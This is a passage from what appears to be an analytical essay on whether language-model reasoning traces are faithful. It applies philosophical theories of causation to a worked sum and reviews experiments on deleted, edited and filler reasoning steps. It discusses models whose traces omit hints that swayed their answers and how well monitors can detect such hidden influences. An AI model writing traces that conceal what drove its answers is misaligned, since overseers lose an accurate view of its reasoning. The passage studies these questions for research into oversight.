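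The second test cannot help with the disputed case, because when necessity is zero, the score is zero whatever the sufficiency. The question also stays in the prompt, so the answer may come from the question rather than from the supposedly sufficient step. A model that answers from the question alone would get a sufficiency of 100%, the same as a model in which every step does suffice.

High scores can also be hard to interpret. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest score on film reviews, with a necessity of 88.3% and a sufficiency of 1.6%. But random guessing would match the original verdict about half the time, so a rate of 1.6% when the model could see the review suggests that the test often failed to get a readable answer, which the scoring would count as a change. If so, the test itself produced part of the apparent dependence on individual steps.

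The True Thinking Score, which Basu and Chakraborty describe as an alternative, handles redundancy better in principle. It averages the size of a step's effect when the rest of the trace is intact with its effect when the rest is disturbed. Suppose that the disturbance also turned off the direct addition. The score for 644 would then be

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\text{effect with direct addition on}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{effect with direct addition off})$$

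With two routes, this equals the Shapley share that Gao proposed, so it too separates only a discarded reading from the other three structures. If the disturbance affects only the trace, adding directly from the question still works, so the score is 0 in all four cases.

*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* scores a step by how far the model's preference for its answer falls after someone corrupts that step. This can detect two active routes, because losing one lowers the preference even if the answer stays the same. It can miss a trace the model used if a backup route fully restores the preference.

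### Which structures each design can distinguish

The table applies the main designs to 204 + 443. Its results hold if the written calculation and the direct addition are the only routes to 647, backups are complete, and no counterweight hides a change in score.

| Test | Working trace | Idle trace | Two active routes | Discarded reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete 644 and record the answer | 647 | 647 | 647 | 647 |
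| Delete 644 and record the score of 647 | Same | Same | Lower | Same |
| Delete 644 with the direct addition held at its original output | Answer lost | 647 | 647, with a lower score | 647 |
| Check whether deleting 644 matters more once the direct addition is off | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Change 644 to 654 with attention frozen from intact traces | 657 | 647 | 647 or 657 | 647 |
| Change the question but keep the original trace's activations | 647 restored | Not restored | Partly restored | Not restored |
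| Necessity × (1 − sufficiency) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fifth and sixth tests also assume that a conflict between the question and the trace does not make the model switch routes. Kang and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that assumption when attention is free to change.

Holding the direct addition at its original output can identify a working trace or two active routes, but it can't distinguish an idle trace from a discarded reading. Turning the direct addition off and then deleting 644 separates those two. Both tests require the researcher to locate the components that perform the direct addition, as Gong and colleagues could do for the backup name movers. This will be harder for written sums. When Kang and colleagues looked for the components that changed after an edit, the changes seemed to involve many parts of the network and to differ from one sum to the next.

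## Whether being read and transformed is enough for faithfulness

Suppose that researchers have established what happened on the first run of 204 + 443. The network took 644 from the trace, added 3 to it and wrote 647, and the direct addition never finished. Deleting "644" still leaves the answer unchanged. Someone could argue that the trace was faithful all the same:

1. A trace is faithful if it truly reports what led to the answer on that run.
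2. What led to the answer is a matter of production, not dependence.
3. Mechanistic evidence, such as an attribution graph or a mark test, can show that a step was a producer.

A step can produce an answer that would have been the same without it. Therefore, finding that the answer stays the same when a step is removed does not refute the claim that the trace was faithful.

This argument combines Hall's distinction with the way interpretability researchers talk about faithfulness, but neither Hall nor those researchers put it forward in this form. Kang and colleagues come close when they write that each step in a trustworthy explanation helps produce the next and also gives a reason to believe it. But they also treat edits to the trace that have no effect as evidence that the model was not using it.

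The first two premises and the possibility of preemption are enough to conclude that a null result does not refute faithfulness. The third premise supports the stronger conclusion that researchers could show a trace to be faithful despite a null result.

### True reports and incomplete ones

Barez and colleagues require dependence, which is more than the first premise requires. They hold that a statement is irrelevant and should not be in the trace if replacing it with its negation leaves the answer unchanged, a standard that "644" fails.

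That demand is reasonable for a justification but strange for a report. A traveller who says she came by the coast road is telling the truth even if she would have taken the inland road had the coast road been shut. The misleading trace that Barez and colleagues describe can also be faulted without the stronger standard. In their example, a model works out the perimeter of a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm, copies a wrong total of 32 from a hint in the prompt, and never mentions the hint. The trace misreports what happened on that run, so the first premise is enough to rule it out.

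Omissions are a harder case for the premise. If both routes were active, the trace accurately reports the written calculation but omits an equally active direct addition. Barez and colleagues, who require completeness, would presumably count the omission against the trace. Zaman and Srivastava would call the trace incomplete, and they have tried to show that much apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. They gave three small models hints, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, and looked at cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer. In these cases, at least 80% of the traces did not mention the hint. They then sampled many traces for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ traces would mention it. With the professor hint and $k = 16$, the chance was close to 0.9 for one model and below 0.5 for the other two. For hints hidden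 in formatting or metadata, the chance hardly rose with $k$.

They take a rising curve as a sign of incompleteness, but it would rise for other reasons too. If each trace independently mentions the hint with probability $p$, the chance of at least one mention is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With $p = 0.13$ and $k = 16$, this is 0.89. We would therefore expect a score near 0.9 if about seven in eight traces left out the hint. Such a score shows that the model can mention the hint, but not that a particular trace without it is a fair summary.

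Their other finding bears more directly on the premise. They divided a hint's effect on the answer into the part that passes through the trace and the part that bypasses it, and found that a hint can act partly through a trace that never mentions it. In that case the written steps did contribute to the answer, but they omit the hint that influenced them. The direct addition in the sum does not pass through the trace, so leaving it out is a different kind of omission.

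How much an omission matters seems to depend on what the trace leaves out. The direct addition uses the same numbers and operation as the written steps, so a reader who knows only the written steps is not misled about why the answer is 647. If the second active route had instead copied a number the user suggested, the reader would be misled. The first premise is safer as the claim that a step is faithful if it truly reports something that led to the answer. The whole trace is less faithful if it leaves out something important.

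### Suzy's throw without production

The second premise says that we need the notion of production to describe what led to the answer. A rule from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl suggests otherwise. They published it in 2001 and revised it in 2005, and Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it. The situation is again a set of variables linked by equations. On the 2015 version, $X = x$ is a cause of an event $E$ if three conditions hold:

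- $X = x$ and $E$ both actually occur.
- There are other variables $H$, with actual values $h$, such that holding them at $h$ and changing $X$ to some other value $x'$ prevents $E$.
- $X$ contains nothing superfluous, so no smaller set of variables would meet the first two conditions.

The second condition does most of the work. In symbols,

$$[X \leftarrow x',\; H \leftarrow h]\;\neg E$$

Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. No actual fact we could hold fixed would make whether the bottle breaks depend on Billy's throw. The earlier versions also allowed suppositions about what did not happen, for instance that Billy never threw. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) applies the 2015 version to neural networks and prefers it because it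 rules out causes that rest only on such suppositions.

The sum uses the same variables as before: $T$ for the presence of "644", $Q$ for the start of the direct addition, $W$ and $D$ for the written and direct routes reaching 647, and $Y$ for the answer. In the first three structures $Y = W \vee D$, while in a discarded reading $Y = D$.

| Structure | Equations for the routes | What to hold fixed | Is "644" a cause of the answer? |
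|---|---|---|---|
| Working trace | $W = T,\; D = Q \wedge \neg W$ | $D = 0$ | Yes |
| Idle trace | $D = Q,\; W = T \wedge \neg D$ | Nothing helps | No |
| Two active routes | $W = T,\; D = Q$ | Nothing helps | Only part of a cause |
| Discarded reading | $D = Q$ | Nothing helps | No |

In the working trace, the direct addition did not arrive at 647, so $D$ is 0. If we hold $D$ at 0 and delete "644", $W$ becomes 0, and then so does $Y$. Someone who rejects Hall's concept of production can therefore still say that "644" caused the answer, and the argument still works with a weaker second premise.

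But the rule does not pick out the same causes as production. Halpern proves that if an effect depends in the ordinary way on a single event, that event is a cause on all three versions. Billy's shot at the enemy fighter is therefore a cause of the bombing, and the sentence that only blocked a misreading of the ticket question is a cause of the answer 647. If a claim of faithfulness means that a step supplied something the model calculated with, the rule counts too many steps as causes.

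It may also be too strict when both routes are active. Changing $T$ alone never changes the answer, whatever else we hold at its actual value, but changing $T$ and $Q$ together does. Halpern therefore calls the pair a cause and each member part of a cause. He also calls a bodyguard's antidote in unpoisoned coffee part of a cause of the drinker's survival, because the antidote and the absence of poison are together a cause. A calculation that actually produced 647 thus has the same status as an antidote to poison that was never there.

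### Who chooses what to hold fixed

Whoever builds the model chooses which variables can be held fixed, and that choice can change what counts as a cause. Halpern describes a forest fire that lightning and a dropped match would each have started alone. If the model has one variable each for the lightning, the match and the fire, the lightning is only part of a cause. He then adds separate variables for whether the fire came from the lightning alone, the match alone, or both. Holding the first two at "no" and removing the lightning leaves no fire in the model, so the lightning becomes a cause in its own right.

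The two active routes to 647 allow the same manoeuvre. A researcher might add only a variable for the direct addition's delivering 647 by itself,

$$D' = D \wedge \neg W, \qquad Y = W \vee D'$$

On the actual run, $D'$ is 0. Holding it there and deleting "644" removes the answer, so "644" is a cause, and the direct addition is not part of one. The corresponding variable for the written route would reverse this result. Halpern considers this dependence on the choice of variables a virtue, since the variables in a model reflect what its maker cares about. It is less desirable in a dispute about faithfulness, because two researchers who agree about everything in the network could disagree about whether the trace caused the answer.

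This particular disagreement would disappear if researchers were allowed to hold fixed only what a component of the network actually did. In the working trace, the direct addition stopped before it reached 647, so holding it fixed means preventing it from going further. With two active routes, $D'$ was 0 only because the written route also delivered 647. Keeping $D'$ at 0 after deleting "644" would require the researcher to silence a direct addition that had been running, which would change what that component did.

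Halpern's treatment of a train switched between two tracks that rejoin presents another difficulty. Flipping the switch is not a cause of the arrival if one variable records which track the train took. It is a cause if each track has its own variable, because we can then hold fixed the fact that the train did not take the left track. Halpern answers that a train failing to go left when the switch points left is less normal than what actually happened, so he would exclude the case.

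The sum has this form when direct addition starts only if "644" is missing. If we keep direct addition switched off, "644" counts as a cause, contrary to Lee and Bareinboim's verdict. Whether it still counts as one then depends on whether we regard a network that fails to fall back on direct addition as abnormal, and it is unclear what "normal" should mean for a network under ablation.

*Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) builds a definition on a related idea, which is to ignore the backup and look for dependence in the simplified model. The choice then becomes which simplifications to allow.

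In practice, researchers cannot avoid choosing variables. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that finds every cause in a given model under Halpern's 2015 rule. The computation it needs can grow exponentially, and the paper demonstrates it on models of up to 15 variables, while an attribution graph can have millions of edges. Researchers must therefore group the parts of a network into variables before they apply the rule. Gong and colleagues came close to following the rule when they held backup heads at their outputs from the undisturbed run. Kang and colleagues' frozen-attention test follows the rule less closely because it uses attention weights from other sums.

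Hitchcock (2007), in *Three Concepts of Causation*, doubts that there is any objective fact for such rules to capture. He thinks the equations already contain everything objective about a case. In a preemption case with an assassin and a backup, we can use the equations to work out what would happen under every change, but we cannot read "the assassin caused the death" directly off them. Hitchcock suspects that this form of words is suited to praise and blame, and that philosophers mistakenly looked for a relation in the world with the same form.

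If he is right, the second premise depends on a question that has no objective answer of the expected kind, but we can restate the defence of the trace without that premise. The equations for the working trace, together with the actual values $W = 1$ and $D = 0$, imply that the network calculated 647 from 644 and that the direct addition did not reach 647. A reader who knows this can judge whether the line "644 + 3 = 647" is accurate without deciding whether 644 was "a cause".

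### Values that researchers can read but the model may not use

According to the third premise, evidence from inside the network can identify producers. A result from a looped model, which runs the same layers several times, shows that evidence that a number was present is not enough to do this. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) tested this model, Ouro, on problems such as one in which Maya has 30 stickers, receives 30 more and uses 13. Ouro never wrote the intermediate total, 60, but the experimenters could decode such totals from its activations at one position.

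To test whether the model used the totals, the researchers replaced part of its activations with values from another problem, early in the calculation so that a finished answer could not override the change. When they altered the part that carried the answer, the written digit changed in 91% of pairs. When they altered the part that carried the total, it changed in only about 4%, less often than when they altered a control quantity that the problem did not call for. The paper leaves open whether the model used the total at that position. This seems right, because the model could have used the total and also had another way to reach the answer.

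Evidence that an answer was present before the trace has the same weakness. This is a reason to combine it with steering (pushing the activations towards a different answer), as Cox and colleagues did.

### Filler text and the content of a step

Filler text is the clearest case of a step that can meet the causal condition and fail the content condition. Lanham and colleagues found that replacing a trace with dots gave models no benefit. In 2024 Pfau, Merrill and Bowman showed that small transformers could learn to compute over meaningless tokens, but only with specially designed training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) recounts both findings and shows that two large open models can compute over such tokens without that training.

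Placing filler between a question and the point where the model had to answer raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on systems of equations from 31% to 61%, and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Dots, counting and the alphabet helped about equally, while scrambled sequences helped less. With filler present, at one middle layer of DeepSeek V3, the answer position's attention to the question fell from about 16% to 3 or 4%, and 13 to 18% went to the filler, which itself attended to the question.

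Brauer and colleagues then replaced the stored vectors that later positions read from the dots with vectors from a problem that had the same arithmetic but a different intermediate value. The answer changed in 34.7% of cases, and in 6.4% it became the other problem's answer. The vectors at the dots therefore carried information that could affect the answer, and the network seems to have read it, transformed it and used the result. Yet the dots do not describe equations, so being read and transformed is not enough for faithfulness, even when the result goes into the answer.

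This also limits what patching can show about a written step. If copying activations at a row of dots can change an answer, copying them at "644" could too, even if the network used that position only as working space. Changing the written number, as in the mark test, is a better test of whether the content matters, because the new number should make no difference if the line was only filler.

Another comparison by Brauer and colleagues suggests that written steps do not usually work like filler dots. With filler, the intermediate values of the equations were spread over the dots, in the same order of layers as when the model answered immediately. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Some of this is expected, since a model has to represent a number to write it. But the different layout is still evidence that the written calculation was not simply the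 silent calculation with words added.

It is unclear how often filler effects matter in practice. *Opening the Black Box* reports that when researchers replaced written steps with placeholders, deeper layers still encoded the missing steps, and suggests that the meaning of steps may matter less than the computing time they provide. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that the benefit depended on the task. Every type of filler helped Qwen3-235B keep count of variables, but none helped on the arithmetic task, where its accuracy stayed near 0%. *Think Fast* (2026) found that counting sequences had no overall effect on frontier models. Repeating the question once slightly helped some of them, including GPT-5.4, but further repeats added nothing.

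Computing time alone is thus a poor general explanation of why written arithmetic helps. But the benefit of repetition suggests another way a step's use can differ from its content. The traces that Kang and colleagues studied begin by copying the user's question. This copy might help by giving the network a second encoding of the numbers, even though it reports no reasoning.

Kang and colleagues also propose a way to make the content condition precise. They turn the text of a trace into a diagram of quantities and operations, match each item to some part of the network, and test whether changing that part has the effects the diagram predicts. The part matched to the number 644 would have to act as the result of 604 + 40 and as an input to the next addition. A row of dots describes no operation, so it has nothing to match. This requirement also answers the relevance objection to process theories,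 since a chalk mark on a billiard ball would not appear in a diagram of why the ball moved.

### Evidence for production

Most of the evidence for the third premise comes from interventions, which measure some kind of dependence. This does not show that production is just a form of dependence, because what a relation is and how we find out about it are separate matters. A doctor may confirm a bacterial infection by giving an antibiotic and watching the fever fall, but the infection is not the same thing as the fever's tendency to fall under treatment. If the patient also has a virus, the fever may persist even though the infection was real and the antibiotic cured it.

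Hall's definition of production refers to other possible runs, because it compares the actual sequence of events with one that has no competing causes, but it doesn't require that the answer would have changed without the step. Interventions can therefore be the best evidence for production, even though production doesn't consist in the dependence they measure.

On this view a null result still has some weight. Suppose that removing an unused step never changes the answer, and that a backup covers a share $r$ of the removals of used steps. Then

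$$\frac{P(\text{used} \mid \text{null})}{P(\text{unused} \mid \text{null})} = r \times \frac{P(\text{used})}{P(\text{unused})}$$

If the odds were even beforehand and $r$ is 0.9, the probability that the model used the step falls only from 50% to 47%. If $r$ is 0.1, it falls to 9%. For an easy sum that the model can do without writing it out, $r$ is probably high, so the null result is weak evidence that the model did not use the step. It is much stronger evidence when the model cannot solve the problem without that step. A null result can therefore be relevant even though it does not refute the claim that the model used the step.

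Positive results can also mislead. Kang and colleagues cite work by Makelov and colleagues showing that an intervention can activate a normally dormant pathway, which makes a component seem to have a role it doesn't ordinarily have. The True-Thinking Score, introduced in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025), has a similar limitation. It counts a step as causally meaningful if the step is necessary, sufficient or both. This criterion provides helpful evidence, because a step that is neither is less likely to have been used. But it would be mistaken as a definition of use, since a step that could produce an answer may not have done so on a given run.

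### Verdicts on the four structures

The next table applies three standards to the step "644". All four structures give a null result when a researcher deletes it.

| Structure | Dependence alone | Production alone | Production plus matching content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working trace | Unfaithful | Faithful | Faithful if the network added 3 to the written 644 |
| Idle trace | Unfaithful | Unfaithful | Unfaithful |
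| Two active routes | Unfaithful | Faithful | The step is faithful on the same condition, but the trace is incomplete |
| Discarded reading | Unfaithful | Unfaithful | Unfaithful |

Some measures test only for dependence, though the people who use them need not think that dependence is enough for faithfulness. One, used by Zaman and Srivastava, replaces the trace with three dots. Another, which they take from Tutek and colleagues, trains the model to unlearn what a step says, and counts the step as faithful only if the model's answer then changes. The model gives that answer without writing a trace, so the written step cannot have produced it. The measure tests whether the answer depends on the knowledge that the step expresses. Barez and colleagues require sound reasoning and completeness as well as dependence, so none of the three columns matches their standard.

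The first two standards disagree about the working trace because of preemption, and about two active routes because of overdetermination. McDonnell explains the second disagreement with a firing squad of eight, each of whom fires a deadly shot. Every member contributed, as the eight bullet holes show, but none made the difference between the prisoner living and dying. In the same way, "644" contributed to the answer but didn't determine whether it was 647 or some other number. However, if contributing in McDonnell's sense were enough for faithfulness, even a comma that shifted the scores slightly would qualify.

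The content column excludes the comma and a "644" that served only as working space. It is less certain whether the column excludes the idle trace.

 

Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness as accuracy about the model's reasoning, and a text can be accurate without helping to produce the answer. Suppose that the direct addition went through 604 and 644 inside the network before it reached 647. The written steps would then describe the calculation correctly, although the network never used the numbers on the page. Kang and colleagues' definitions allow for this, since a justification that plays no causal role may or may not be faithful. They contrast this case with a person who recalls the answer to 4 + 7 from memory and then writes out steps that never took place. Those invented steps are unfaithful, whereas the accurate steps in the addition example fail only a standard that requires the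 text to have helped produce the answer.

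## Which uses of a reasoning trace need which relation

People read reasoning traces for different purposes, and a step that matters for one purpose may not matter for another. Hall finds that the philosophical uses of causation divide in a similar way. Some need production, some need dependence, and explanation needs both.

### Decision, persistence and explanation

A rational decision is based on how outcomes depend on the choice. Hall imagines a weak player who wants only for the team to win. If the player stays on the bench, the team is certain to win. If the player insists on playing, the team will probably lose, but the player will have helped to produce any win. The sensible choice is obviously to stay on the bench, even though the player can help to produce a win only by playing.

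Production can still matter to a decision if it is part of what the person wants. A player who wants to contribute to a win, not just see one, has a reason to play. The player still decides by asking how contributing to a win depends on the choice.

The persistence of an object requires production. Plausibly, an earlier and a later electron stage belong to the same electron only if the earlier one is a cause of the later one. They are not stages of one electron if the earlier one merely prevented something that would have prevented the later one. But if the earlier stage helped to produce the later one, it doesn't matter that a backup process would have put an electron in the same place anyway.

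Hall describes Billy running to stop Suzy from throwing a rock at a window. He trips, and the window breaks. The question "Why did the window break?" can then be a request for either of two explanations. It can mean "What led up to the breaking?", and the answer is Suzy's throw. It can also mean "Why did the window break, given that Billy had set out to stop her?", and the answer is that he tripped.

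### Four uses of a trace

*Explaining a past answer* usually means saying what led up to it, which requires production. If the trace for 204 + 443 was a working trace, the model got 647 by adding 3 to the written 644. An explanation based on dependence would have to leave out both the written 644 and the direct addition, because the model would still answer 647 if only one of them were removed.

But suppose the user had suggested 637, and the model wrote "that figure is ten too low" before doing the addition. If someone asks why it answered 647 despite the suggestion, "because 644 + 3 = 647" doesn't answer the question. The question is about dependence, so the relevant step is the sentence that rejected the suggestion, provided the model would otherwise have accepted it.

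*Correcting an answer by editing a step* is a decision, so it requires dependence. The user needs to know what the model would write after that particular edit. Suppose the model misreads 443 as 433, writes 604 + 30 = 634, and reaches 637. A user changes 634 to 644 and lets the model continue. The number 634 helped produce the wrong answer, but a direct addition with the same misreading also gives 637. If the model ignores the edited number and uses the direct addition instead, the correction fails.

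Most of the tests described so far insert an error into a correct trace, so they don't directly measure how a model responds when a user corrects a faulty one. The model may readily accept a corrected number even if it rejects false ones.

*Predicting behaviour in changed conditions* also requires dependence, but in the new conditions. Suppose a developer wants to know whether the model will still add correctly if the software cuts its traces short. For 204 + 443 it would, because it can add the numbers directly, although knowing that 644 produced 647 might suggest that it will fail. But the null result for that sum would be a poor guide to sums of seven-digit numbers, which the model may be unable to add directly. Knowing which routes exist, and when each one works, helps with both predictions.

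*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) rewards a model for traces that let an observer predict its answers to altered questions. With models of up to 235 billion parameters, monitors became 35 percentage points more accurate at detecting the influence of cues such as misleading hints. The gain was 2 points on more general alterations, and the improvement did not extend to cues that discourage an answer. A trace could earn the training reward without helping to produce the answer. For example, if a model correctly writes that it tends to adopt the user's figure, an observer can use that sentence to predict its answers even if the sentence has no effect on them.

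*Judging whether a model reasoned acceptably* requires production. Suppose a teacher sets 204 + 443 as a test, and the prompt accidentally includes an answer key. One model does the written addition and would have copied the key only if that had failed. Another copies the key and would have added the numbers only if there had been no key. Deleting either the intermediate sum "644" or the key changes neither model's answer. The teacher can therefore distinguish the models only by what produced their answers, since judging by dependence on the trace would reject both and judging by dependence on the key would accept both.

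As with the electron, the teacher needs to know whether the number in the answer came from the number in the trace, not just whether they match. Hall makes the related point that if something awful will happen whatever a person does, it may still matter a great deal to them whether they helped bring it about. The teacher may also object that the honest model was ready to copy, but that is a judgement about what the model would do in other conditions, so dependence is the right relation for it.

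Showing that a trace helped to produce an answer is not enough for a favourable verdict, because the trace may leave out something else that also helped. Barez and colleagues argue that written rationales are neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. A trace may also be too illegible to judge. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* evaluates 14 models, many of which often wrote traces that people could hardly read, especially on harder questions. Accuracy fell heavily when a model received only the legible parts of its trace, so the answers depended on text that a judge could not assess. But across repeated attempts at the same question, illegibility had no real correlation with performance.

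### How dependence changes with difficulty

In September 2026 Renee Jia and Di Mu published *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, which measures how much a model's answers depend on its written steps in different tasks. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, changed one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. Some changes were numerical, such as a different number or operator, and others were textual, such as a confident assertion of a wrong answer.

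Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open model from Google, produced 21,238 continuations from 7,691 traces. A continuation counted as silent bypass if the model reached the right answer without mentioning the change, as self-correction if it pointed out the error and fixed it, and as error propagation if it followed the changed step to a wrong answer.

| Task | Accuracy before the change | Silent bypass | Self-correction | Error propagation |
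|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| Multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU) | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The split between silent bypass and self-correction is unreliable. A language model assigned most of the labels, and when the researchers reworded its instructions, the share labelled silent bypass ranged from 4% to 89%. Error propagation is a more reliable category, and two people who labelled 500 continuations agreed on it every time. But they found that the automatic scoring had marked some right answers on the hard reasoning tasks as wrong. In a random sample, they put error propagation on those tasks at 24%, compared with 44% in the original labels. That is still higher than the 15% for MMLU and 0% for GSM8K.

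Jia and Mu also checked whether the kind of change, rather than the difficulty of the task, explained the pattern. Numerical changes propagated in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics and 64.5% on hard multi-step arithmetic. Textual changes propagated in 6.5% and 18.6% of cases, respectively. Across 28,584 continuations, they attribute 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explains to difficulty and 0.8% to the kind of change. But on hard arithmetic, numerical changes propagated more than three times as often as textual ones, so a step seems to matter most when the task is hard and the change affects the calculation.

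Difficulty here depends on the model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was less accurate than Gemma on all three sets and propagated errors more often on each, in up to 65.5% of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained for long reasoning, propagated errors in only 16.8% of cases on the hard reasoning tasks, even though it had originally answered just 20.2% of those questions correctly. Training for reasoning can evidently make an answer depend less on any one step.

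The bypass rate does not show what the model had done with the original step, so Jia and Mu go too far when they conclude that on easy tasks the trace carries no signal for a monitor because the model ignores it. They acknowledge that a high rate is consistent with a trace that reflects the model's computation. A high rate is bad news for a user who wants to correct an answer by editing the trace, but it is much less useful to a teacher who wants to know how the model reached that answer.

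They also worry that on hard tasks errors spread before a monitor can intervene. This matters if the monitor has to act while the model is writing, but a monitor that reads the finished trace before anyone uses the answer has more time.

### When the model has to write

If dependence grows with difficulty, production and dependence might converge once a model cannot reach the answer without writing. Hall's account of why the two usually coincide supports this. Suppose an event *c* belongs to the only minimally sufficient set for *e* at some time. The other events at that time cannot be sufficient without *c*, because if they were, they would contain a second minimally sufficient set. So without *c*, *e* will not occur unless whatever happens in place of *c* helps to bring it about. In Hall's example of this exception, Suzy throws at a window. If she had not thrown, her hand would have dropped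 onto a switch and set off a catapult aimed at the same window. Hall considers such arrangements atypical.

A model appears to meet this condition when a problem is too long to solve in a single pass and it has to write out its reasoning. Deleting the whole trace should then prevent it from reaching the answer.

Single steps are different. Suppose a model has to add ten numbers, $a_1$ to $a_{10}$, and can perform at most two additions in one pass. It writes a running total $s_k$ after each number, and normally computes the next one as $s_{k+1} = s_k + a_{k+1}$. If a researcher deletes $s_k$, the model can still compute

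$$s_{k+1} = s_{k-1} + a_k + a_{k+1}$$

which takes two additions. Deleting any one total therefore leaves the answer unchanged, even though each total helped to produce the next and the model could not have managed without the trace. Deleting two totals in a row would require three additions, and the model would fail. In general, a model that can perform $m$ additions at once can lose up to $m - 1$ consecutive totals. Production and dependence converge for the trace as a whole and for long enough stretches of it, but not for every step.

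Kang and colleagues similarly accept that traces probably matter more on harder tasks, but they suspect that models will still work around edited steps, because each step is much easier than the whole task.

Models trained to reason also behave as if they had Hall's catapult, in that interfering with the trace sets off the process that restores the answer. This arrangement, which Hall thought unusual, is ordinary in these models. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine such models on problems that all of them had solved, including olympiad mathematics. They interfered with each trace in seven ways, for example by inserting a false fact or replacing a step with a paragraph from Wikipedia, and then sampled eight continuations. In most conditions, more than half of the eight were correct on nearly every problem.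 The models often wrote phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" before recovering, and some kinds of interference made the traces more than three times as long.

An answer can also depend on part of a trace without being produced from it. When von Recum and colleagues paraphrased the trace without changing its content, expressions of doubt became rarer and accuracy fell. Lanham and colleagues had found in 2023 that paraphrased traces worked about as well as the originals, so the effect may be particular to newer models that rely on self-correction. If the missing doubt explains the fall, some answers depend on words like "wait", which supply no material for the calculation and only protect it from errors. Paraphrasing also changes other features of style, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of these words.

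### Training answers to depend on steps

Some researchers try to create dependence where it is missing. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, introduced Counterfactual Sensitivity Regularization. (The version of January 2026 has the title *Causal Consistency Regularization*.) During training, the model writes a trace $T$ for a question $X$. A second network then alters the trace, for instance by changing a plus to a minus, and a checker confirms that the result, $T'$, is no longer valid. Training minimises

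$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{task} - \lambda\, D_{KL}\big(p(Y \mid T, X)\;\|\;p(Y \mid T', X)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{task}$ penalises wrong answers, $Y$ is the answer, and $\lambda$ is a weight, normally 0.5. The last term is the KL divergence between the answer probabilities for the two traces, so the model does better when breaking the trace changes its answer.

Akter and colleagues define sensitivity as the share of correctly answered questions for which changing the logic of the trace changes the answer. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with the new method.

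| Task | Sensitivity, ordinary → new | Accuracy, ordinary → new |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 22.4% → 85.1% | 81.3% → 80.5% |
| Questions that combine several documents (HotpotQA) | 25.1% → 84.6% | 78.1% → 77.2% |
| Logical deduction (ProofWriter) | 19.8% → 82.3% | 76.8% → 76.1% |
| Biomedical questions (PubMedQA) | 28.7% → 67.3% | 70.8% → 70.1% |

The efficient version of the method added an 8.7% overhead to training. The model was also sensitive to kinds of alteration absent from its training, at rates between 64% and 77%.

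These large gains in dependence could come from different changes in the network. If the model was not using the trace before training, it may have started to, which would make the trace more faithful. If the model was already using the trace, training may only have removed a backup way of reaching the answer. The trace would then be no more faithful than before, although a removal test could now confirm that the model used it.

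The remaining possibility is that the network still gets 647 from the direct addition but learns to suppress that result whenever the trace contains an error. A correct "644" prevents the suppression, so the answer depends on it in the way the bombing depends on Billy's shot. Sensitivity could then reach 100% even though the written calculation plays no part in producing the answer.

The training objective rewards all three changes, because it counts any difference between the two sets of probabilities. In one example, Akter and colleagues altered a trace so that it contained 20 + 8. A standard model kept its original answer of 12, while the trained model answered 28, a choice that a mere alarm would not explain. The overall sensitivity figures are less informative because they count any changed answer. A stricter measure would count only answers that follow from the altered trace.

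Training did not remove every backup. In the 4.7% of GSM8K cases where the problem allowed several lines of reasoning, sensitivity was only 52.1%. Akter and colleagues count these cases among the method's failures, but a model that used its written steps and had a sound alternative would also show low sensitivity.

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, aim for something more selective than sensitivity. They work out which earlier steps each step needs as support, and divide the model's dependence on its earlier text into a part $D_2$ that comes from those steps and a part $D_1$ that comes from elsewhere in the trace. The unfaithful share is

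$$\frac{D_1}{D_1 + D_2}$$

In the line "644 + 3 = 647", dependence on the step that gave 644 would count as faithful, and any further dependence on the step that gave 604 would not. Liu and colleagues report that fine-tuning based on this idea improved the targeted properties without reducing accuracy. Their measure still tests for dependence, so an alarm that checks 644 would count as faithful. Like mutual information with the question held fixed, it gives no result if the model always writes the same trace for 204 + 443.

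### The cost in robustness

Training for sensitivity tends to discourage the recovery that von Recum and colleagues observed. In *LIFT*, for example, Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) replace a step with an irrelevant fact, let the model rewrite the rest, and score the step by how much the log-probability of the original answer falls. They then train the model on the rewritten text only where the score is between 0.5 and 8. They explain that below 0.5, the model has typically ignored the replacement or corrected itself. The training data therefore leave out most of the successful recoveries.

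After training, the average score of Qwen3-8B on GSM8K rose from 0.58 to 1.33. Replacing a step then made the original answer about 3.8 times less likely, compared with about 1.8 times before training. Swaroop and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy for any model, but in their results Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 50% to 41%, with error ranges that do not overlap.

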